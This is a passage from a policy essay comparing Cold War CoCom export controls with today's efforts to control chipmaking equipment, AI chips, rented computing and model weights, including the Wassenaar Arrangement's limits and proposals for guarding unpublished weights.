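The Soviet Union collapsed that December. According to Casey, many allies then saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy, and Washington was ambivalent about keeping it. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's 17 members agreed on 16 November 1993 to end it and set up a new body. They closed CoCom on 31 March 1994, before deciding what the new body would do. In the meantime each government kept applying the CoCom lists under its own law.

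Six countries that had cooperated with CoCom from outside, including Sweden and Switzerland, joined the talks in 1994. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined in September 1995. The United States had held up Russia's entry over Russian arms sales to Iran, but relented after Moscow promised to sign no new contracts. Russia's membership mattered because the new body would cover conventional arms, and Russia was one of the world's largest arms exporters.

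In December 1995, 28 governments announced the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they had met. Its first full meeting, in April 1996, adjourned without agreement. When it resumed in July, 33 founding members approved the rules, and the new control lists took effect that November.

### The two sets of rules

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) show how much the members gave up.

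| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No state or group of states |
| Membership | At most 17 countries, all American allies | 33 founders and now 42 members, including Russia; open to any qualifying country that all the members accept |
| Changing the control list | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Selling a listed item | Any member could block sales of the most sensitive goods | Each government decides for itself |
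| After one member refuses a sale | The others could not make the same sale without CoCom's consent | The others may make it, but for more sensitive goods must report it within 60 days |

Suppose Germany refuses to sell a sensitive laser to a Chinese company. Germany reports the refusal, but other members do not have to refuse similar sales. Russia can approve an essentially identical sale the following week and has up to 60 days to tell the other members. If Russia approves the sale more than three years after Germany's refusal, this rule does not require Russia to report it.

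Under CoCom, any member could veto another member's proposed export or an addition to the list of controlled goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement kept only the veto over the list, so one member can block a new control but cannot block another member's export.

In 2001 the Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the international export control regimes, partly because members could undercut one another. That summer a senior Commerce Department official said he was exploring arrangements among a few key countries to control particular technologies. After the attacks of 11 September, the US government turned its attention to terrorist groups, a problem for which Casey notes Wassenaar was fairly well suited. The idea of a smaller group is therefore at least 25 years old, but governments had little reason to pursue it while no great power seemed threatening.

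### Working around Russia

Adding an item to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years even when members cooperate, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025). Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block updates. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Russia has also used the information members share to gather intelligence.

Wassenaar and the other regimes changed their lists in 2024 despite the partial deadlock. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) says that Russia's behaviour limited the number of changes.

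Several governments responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". France, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain were among the EU countries that wrote national lists of emerging technologies. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools, and let exporters ship them without a licence to countries with matching controls, such as Britain and Japan. The exemption rewarded governments for adopting such controls, much as Wolf and Weinstein propose.

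The EU's national lists differed in wording and coverage. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that an EU country can require licences for items on another member's list, but each government still decides whether to do so. A common list would be simpler, but EU law lets the Commission add items only to match commitments that member states have accepted within an international regime, and Russia was blocking new commitments in Wassenaar.

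In May 2025 the EU member states told the Commission that they had all accepted extra commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the Arrangement itself had not agreed on the items. This allowed the Commission to add the items to the EU list. According to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the new entries took effect on 15 November 2025. They are numbered in a "500 series" and include quantum computers and equipment for lithography and etching.

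A second round took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the export software company AEB. The additions include equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced lithography, machines for cleaning single wafers, and certain advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). In July the European Commission had asked, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), to extend its power to update the list by another five years, so the workaround may become routine.

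All 27 EU governments accepted the first round, which is more agreement than sceptics might expect, since only some of their countries make chip equipment. But the controls they accepted are much weaker than a CoCom embargo. The EU list requires a licence for exports to any country outside the Union, and the exporter's own government decides whether to grant it. A government that wants its companies to keep selling to China can therefore support a new entry and still license those sales.

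Ten days after the second round took effect, Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported that the EU had told Washington not to impose its chip restrictions on Europe. The two positions are consistent because European governments will list sensitive equipment together but do not want the United States to decide which sales to China they must refuse.

### What the Dutch and Japanese agreed to in 2023

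In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment. It is the agreement that most resembles CoCom, though it involved only three governments. Rogowsky (2026), in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, writes that it was informal and that the governments declined to publish its terms. CoCom's founders had also kept their arrangement quiet, to avoid political trouble at home and retaliation from the Soviet bloc.

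The two allies announced their plans that March. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data cited by CSIS. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase may have been ordinary growth in Chinese chipmaking, but the timing and the countries of origin suggest that much of it was stockpiling ahead of the controls.

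A standing committee could have reduced this delay by having every member's controls start on the same day. It would not necessarily have decided faster, given how long CoCom argued over some items.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan needed a new law. The Dutch relied on an EU provision that allows national controls for reasons of public security, and Japan used its 1949 foreign trade act. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why allies have done less than the United States. It does explain some of the gaps, because allies' legal powers come close to American ones only for list-based controls. The table shows the position in March 2025.

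| Kind of control | United States | Main allies |
|---|---|---|
| Goods on a list | Yes, including goods no regime has listed | Yes, including goods no regime has listed |
| Sales to named companies | Broad, through the Entity List | Narrower in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; EU countries must use sanctions law |
| Unlisted goods for a particular use | Covers making advanced chips in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
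| Services by citizens and companies | Covers help with making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| Foreign-made goods based on national technology | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

The last gap matters because a company can move production. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal and largely defeated the purpose of the requirement. Companies could get around a Dutch or Japanese control on equipment for China in the same way, although moving production of lithography machines would be much harder than moving production of chemicals.

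Some allies can restrict their companies through other laws. South Korea has used an industrial secrets law to stop firms transferring technology to China, and Taiwan restricts its citizens and companies from helping China's chip industry. But South Korea had not adopted export controls to match the American ones when Lind and Mastanduno wrote in 2025. In December 2024 the United States extended its product rule to South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and offered a possible exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls.

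### Waivers without a committee

The Biden administration's waivers for the Chinese factories of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC covered restricted technology below the most advanced level. The chairman of SK Hynix had said that if the company gave up the Chinese market, "we won't be able to recover". In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would end these open-ended waivers. It then replaced them with approvals for 2026, which gave Washington a regular chance to refuse.

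Lind and Mastanduno compare the waivers to CoCom's exceptions. But all CoCom members had a say on exceptions, including American ones, whereas Washington grants the waivers alone. The Dutch and Japanese governments have no vote on what Samsung may install in China, even though their own companies are giving up equipment sales there. Even a sensible waiver may make the other partners suspect that they are giving up more than their share.

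Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States needs to acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. The 2023 restrictions were controversial in Tokyo because some politicians and business leaders feared that Japan would provoke Beijing and hurt firms that depended on Chinese customers. Reported disputes inside the Trump administration about selling Nvidia's chips to China then made it harder for allies to believe that Washington would bear its share of the cost.

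### Why agreement is harder than it was

Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than about 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade. By contrast, *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes China as the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difficulty, because a coalition would restrict only chips and equipment, leaving most of that trade alone. Still, China could retaliate against any of it, so a government deciding whether to block the export of a lithography machine also has to consider its car exports.

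The allies also disagree about how dangerous China is. Moscow threatened most CoCom members directly, and repeated crises over Berlin and elsewhere reminded them of it. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has moved closer to the United States. South Korea and Taiwan are also near China, but they worry that antagonising it could bring economic punishment or draw them into a war between the great powers. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese military threat, and European concern about China comes largely from its support for Russia in Ukraine.

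Support for controls does not depend only on fear, however. The Netherlands faces less danger from China than Taiwan does, yet it has restricted equipment that matters more than almost anything else the coalition can restrict. American pressure and ASML being Dutch partly explain this. Where the machines are made may be a better predictor of which governments will take part than how threatened they feel.

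China's ability to retaliate is the largest change since CoCom. China supplies most of the world's graphite, gallium, germanium and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted mineral exports in response to American controls. It reportedly told South Korean companies that they could lose access to Chinese rare earths if they sent equipment containing them to American military contractors. In 2022 its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow" closer Dutch alignment with Washington.

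CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that expand Beijing's economic powers. It says China can now apply export controls to named countries and companies, and to goods outside its borders. Most American allies cannot do the same.

China used these powers in July 2026, after the EU imposed sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia. In response, China banned exports of dual-use goods to 14 European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026), the ban also forbade organisations and individuals in other countries to pass Chinese dual-use goods on to the 14. European companies were already subject to American re-export controls, which they had complained about for decades.

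Even the United States has yielded to such threats. In May 2025 it began requiring licences for sales of chip design software to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, as Rogowsky recounts. If Washington gives up a control to get magnets, smaller allies can hardly expect to withstand the same pressure alone. Sharing the burden is a good argument for a coalition, but only if its members would help one another when China retaliated. CoCom had no arrangement for helping members that faced retaliation, and seldom needed one.

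### Could three governments be enough?

The best reply to this pessimism is that a coalition on chipmaking equipment would need few members. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are used to make the most advanced chips. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the other advanced equipment. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that a new CoCom would work, but they accept that this concentration favours cooperation. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) want the United States to rally its partners around controls on this equipment.

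A unanimity rule is also much easier to manage among three governments than among 17 or 42. The three would not have to persuade Russia or wait for countries with no chip industry. They could leave most trade with China unrestricted, which would make the trade figures less of an obstacle. They have already reached one agreement of this kind.

But in a group of three, each member is indispensable. CoCom could survive some French laxity because the other members still controlled many of the same goods. If the Dutch left a lithography coalition, the coalition would lose the only supplier of the most important machines. That gives the Dutch government great bargaining power and makes it an obvious target for Chinese threats. South Korea would also have to cooperate, either as a member or under the American product rule, if the controls were to cover memory.

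The Dutch have already tried to reduce their exposure. Rogowsky reports that they disliked being the only EU country openly targeting China and pressed for a common European approach. The 500 series partly gave them one. The Netherlands published changes to its national rules within ten days of the first EU entries taking effect, and some of its controls are now based on a list shared by 27 governments. China can still punish the Netherlands for refusing a particular licence, since the Dutch government still makes that decision, but the requirement to apply for one is no longer unique to the Netherlands.

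The most workable arrangement may therefore have two layers. The few countries that make the equipment would agree on what to refuse to export, and a larger group would adopt the same list and help any member that China punishes. The first layer exists in a loose form and more countries are adopting the list, but they have not yet promised to help each other.

Even a group of three would find it hard to restore CoCom's veto over individual sales. The Netherlands would have to let the United States and Japan block an ASML licence, and the United States would have to let the Netherlands block Nvidia's H200 sales. The United States accepted a veto over its own exports under CoCom, but the other members almost never used it, and the Dutch would have good reason to use it now.

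## How AI chips and models differ from the goods CoCom controlled

The few countries that make chipmaking equipment could agree on which machines to keep from China, but a coalition might also want to control AI chips, rented computing and model weights. CoCom's methods worked best on goods that had few suppliers, stayed where the buyer installed them and took years to copy. Lithography machines still have these traits, but model weights are files that can be copied quickly, so controlling them is more like protecting a secret than restricting the sale of a machine.

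| | Chipmaking equipment | AI chips | Rented computing | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few firms, mostly American, Dutch and Japanese | A few designers, most of whom rely on TSMC's factories; Huawei in China | Cloud companies in many countries | A handful of leading labs, or anyone with a copy once a lab publishes |
| Counting and inspection | Fairly easy, at known plants | Possible by serial number, but the chips are small and numerous | Only through customer and payment records | No reliable way to count copies |
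| Continuing service | Constant need for engineers, parts and software | Some need for software updates and spares | The provider can cut the customer off at any time | None |
| Copying | Takes many years | Takes years, and needs the equipment | A customer can keep a model trained on rented chips | Perfect copies within hours |
| Useful life | A decade or more | Several years | Same as the chips | Months at the frontier |

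### A machine, a shipment of chips and a file

Each nine-axis milling machine that Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller about nine metres across, according to King's College London. Computer specialists had to set up the controllers in Leningrad, and the sale included a five-year service agreement. An investigator who suspected the deal could look for a machine two storeys high and the foreign engineers who kept visiting it.

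Suppose a smuggler wants to move 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, worth about $75 million at $25,000 each. Eight chips fit in a server weighing roughly 130 kilograms, so the whole load would weigh about 49 tonnes. But the smuggler can split it into hundreds of shipments, and a customs officer who seizes one server stops only eight chips.

A model with a trillion parameters is even easier to move. Parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights, and at one byte each they fill a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that file in about 2.2 hours, and the sender keeps the original.

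The file would save its new owner a great deal of computing. An American rule of January 2025 would have begun to control models at 10^26 training calculations. A training run of that size would take about 2.7 years on 3,000 H200 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed, which is about 990 trillion calculations per second at the precision often used for training.

Running the finished model takes far less hardware. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold the terabyte file and some working data. One eight-chip server could therefore run a stolen model, and all 3,000 chips could run 375 copies. Chip controls would limit how many copies a thief could run, but they would not stop the thief from using the model.

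### Equipment is the closest match

Chipmaking equipment has most of the features that made the milling machines controllable. A lithography machine is large, and governments can find out which plants have one. They can also reduce its value after delivery by stopping its servicing, as Norway did when Kongsberg ended its support for the propeller machines.

Advanced chipmaking technology is also slow to copy. In early 2025 CEPA quoted ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that American measures were leaving China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chip manufacturing. Huawei and others have made progress since then, and ASML, which sells chipmaking machines, is not a neutral judge of how hard they are to replace. But even if the gap were half as long, refusing to sell the machines would matter for years.

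However, equipment controls are slow to affect AI. A milling machine made propellers directly, whereas a lithography machine makes chips that a company must then install and use to train a model. China could also keep using its existing machines and chips for some time after a ban. Equipment controls therefore matter less to people who expect the next two years of AI progress to be decisive.

### Finding chips after the sale

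AI chips resemble the computers on CoCom's lists. Both are physical goods with few original suppliers, but buyers can resell them easily, and a fixed performance limit soon covers ordinary products. The January 2025 rule kept the strictest chip controls at a processing performance score of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, already exceeded that score. American officials dealt with this partly by offering easier terms for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

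Controls with an expiry date suit chips better than lithography machines. The AI Overwatch Act, which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. After 18 months, Nvidia should be selling better chips, and Congress could reconsider whether Blackwell sales still need to be restricted.

Knowing where the chips are is the harder problem. On 3 December senators repeatedly asked Jensen Huang how many had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire reports that Huang gave no clear answer. The kind of registry Galeev and Sastry support would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and update the entry after every resale.

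The January 2025 rule contained a partial version of this. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, sets out the duties of data centre operators with advance American approval. Every February and August, they would have reported how many advanced chips they had at each site and accounted for any they had lost, moved or resold, and any that had failed. They would also have had to report thefts and losses in transit within 30 days. Operators without this approval, who were the most likely to hide something, had no such duties.

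A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips.

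Adding delay can only make a chip seem farther from the server. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could put it in another machine near the server. Owners could also keep chips offline, so officials would need to decide how long a chip could go without answering before they treated it as missing. Like a registry, the check would not reveal who was renting the chip.

CoCom's nearest equivalent to location checks on AI chips was List III, its watch list of goods that members tracked after sale. Members needed the buyer's cooperation to track a machine inside a Soviet factory, whereas a location check on a chip could run automatically from another country.

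CoCom monitored goods it was willing to let the Soviet bloc have, whereas a chip registry would mostly track goods sold to friendly countries, to make sure they stayed there. A registry of the H200s Washington has licensed for China would be closer to CoCom's system. Either registry would be more manageable than the inspections British officials thought too expensive in 1990, because AI chips lose much of their strategic value within several years.

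### Renting leaves the chips behind

Customs officers cannot stop a Chinese company from renting a server in Malaysia, so the American rule of November 2026 is based on who the customer is. CoCom sometimes judged a buyer's purpose too, but nearly always before the machine was delivered.

Renting out computing power has advantages for a regulator over selling the hardware. A cloud company that discovers a forbidden customer can close the account and keep the chips, whereas a computer that has been sold usually cannot be recovered. The company also has records of how much computing each customer uses, which the supplier of the Kama River computer refused to let its staff collect.

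Closing a customer's cloud account does not recover a model the customer has already trained. The January 2025 rule included a warning to cloud companies that helping a foreign customer train a very large model could make them party to an illegal export of its weights. They were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to take the model abroad. The comparison with CoCom is therefore partial, because the supplier keeps control of the computing but may not keep control of the trained model, which is the most valuable thing the computing produces.

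### The attempt to control model weights

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have imposed the first American export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS focused on weights because training a new set is much harder than learning a model's basic design, which developers often publish or competitors can work out. It also warned that stolen weights could be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

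The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10^26 calculations. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that officials chose this measure as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The control also covered some foreign models trained on chips subject to American rules, again through the foreign direct product rule.

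Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could have avoided the licence by storing the weights securely and keeping them out of China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Twelve of the 18 had belonged to CoCom, and all the others except Taiwan had cooperated with it from outside. People elsewhere could still have used the models through an app or an API, a connection that lets software send a model questions and receive answers.

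The list of allies caused trouble, mainly because it also determined who could buy chips freely. CEPA pointed out that the Baltic states and Czechia would face limits despite belonging to both NATO and the EU, as would India and Singapore. It expected the rule to strengthen European demands for independence from American technology. CoCom had avoided ranking friendly countries so openly, partly because it kept its arrangements with non-members quiet.

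The rule also had large exemptions. It did not control published weights, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that it exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best published one. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an online essay, argues that such exemptions made the rule "largely symbolic". That criticism is fair if the rule was meant to keep a given level of ability from China for years, but it made sense to stop controlling a model once a better one was free to download if the aim was to protect the newest models from theft.

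The Trump administration announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued mainly that the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Officials promised a replacement, but the withdrawal left model weights without the controls the rule would have created.

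A year later, the US government went further in one respect by restricting the use of two models whose weights had not left their developer. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the order applied even to foreign nationals in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

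Anthropic took both models offline and said that the government had not specified its security concerns (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The episode shows how completely a government can control a model that one company hosts, but also how blunt that control can be, since American users lost access too.

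### Why published weights escape

American export rules exempt most published, unclassified software. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines software as published when it has been made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A developer can therefore usually take model weights outside export controls by posting them for anyone to download.

Congress could change the exemption, but a ban might face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A court might treat weights differently because people cannot read them the way they read code. The practical obstacle is greater, because no government can collect every copy of a file once thousands of people have it.

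Three releases in late 2026 show the difficulty a coalition would face. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. France and the United States would presumably belong to any new coalition, so it would have to start by restraining companies in its own member countries.

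A ban on publishing open-weight models would deny China little. On the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi scored 337 and Ergo scored 323, so Chinese companies already had a better free model than Ergo. A ban might still keep dangerous models from criminals, but only if Moonshot observed it too.

Publishing model weights also has strong American support. Microsoft (2026) argued in an August letter that downloadable models make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable, and give Americans more control over the technology they use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it.

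Raschka measured how far these models trail closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each one's score. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Ergo was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
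|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Epoch AI, using a different index, found a similar average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. The gap may be wider on tests that developers cannot see in advance. An earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. All these figures leave out the stronger models that labs have not released.

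CoCom's members worried about losing leads of several years. A lead of three or four months in AI models is too short to protect with a list like CoCom's, which members revised every few years and where a dispute over one item could last a decade. A better model might be free online before a committee had defined which models were dangerous.

### Distillation

A company can also learn from a closed model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The resulting model can gain useful skills for much less than they originally cost to develop, though it will not be an exact copy.

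On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Western companies use it too, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors.

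It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the gap should widen as American labs get better at blocking distillation, other things being equal.

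CoCom faced a similar problem when it considered whether Soviet engineers could copy a product from a sample, but it could refuse to sell the sample. An AI company sells answers to millions of customers, and questions from a customer distilling its model can look much like everyone else's. A billion words of answers take up only about 6 gigabytes, less than a hundredth the size of a one-terabyte model. The more promising defences are checks on who opens accounts, limits on unusually heavy use, and warnings between companies when the same customer uses several names.

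### The case for guarding unpublished weights

Weights that labs keep private are a much better target for control, because a few companies hold them at a limited number of sites. Allies would also lose few exports by protecting them. Labs already have commercial reasons to prevent theft, but they may spend less on security than governments would like, because they would not suffer all the harm if a stolen model were misused.

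A thief could steal an unreleased model and do harm in the few months before an equally good one is free. Guarding models can therefore matter despite the strongest objection to it, which is that free models soon catch up. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said there was no immediate threat to the public, but both companies brought forward their own move to newer standards to the first half of 2027. Someone who stole such a model could look for the same weaknesses while other organisations were still making the change.

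Theft also cannot be undone. A lab can correct or switch off a model it hosts, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot do so with a stolen copy. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in 2024 that people with a model's weights can remove its safeguards by training it further, and that customising a model takes far less skill and computing power than building one. NTIA was discussing published weights, but a thief could do the same with stolen ones.

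The security conditions in the withdrawn rule are a useful starting point for protecting weights. Data centres outside the United States would have had to keep the weights on dedicated machines, screen staff and control how fast information could leave. They would also have needed extra protection on any connection through which someone could extract the weights within six months.

For a terabyte file, that works out to about 63 kilobytes per second. At that speed, a thief would need roughly 2,000 times the 2.2 hours required on a gigabit link, which gives guards a good chance of noticing. A busy chatbot must send text much faster than that, so its operator cannot rely on a slow connection. The rule would have limited such services to a narrow, closely checked API that returned answers without exposing the weights.

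Allies that host American labs' models would need to adopt these standards too, since a copy stolen from a badly guarded data centre in Tokyo or Dublin is as useful to a thief as one stolen from California. Governments could test the defences by hiring specialists to try to steal a harmless file the size of a model. Some should pose as trusted employees, because limiting network speeds will not stop someone who can walk out with a disk.
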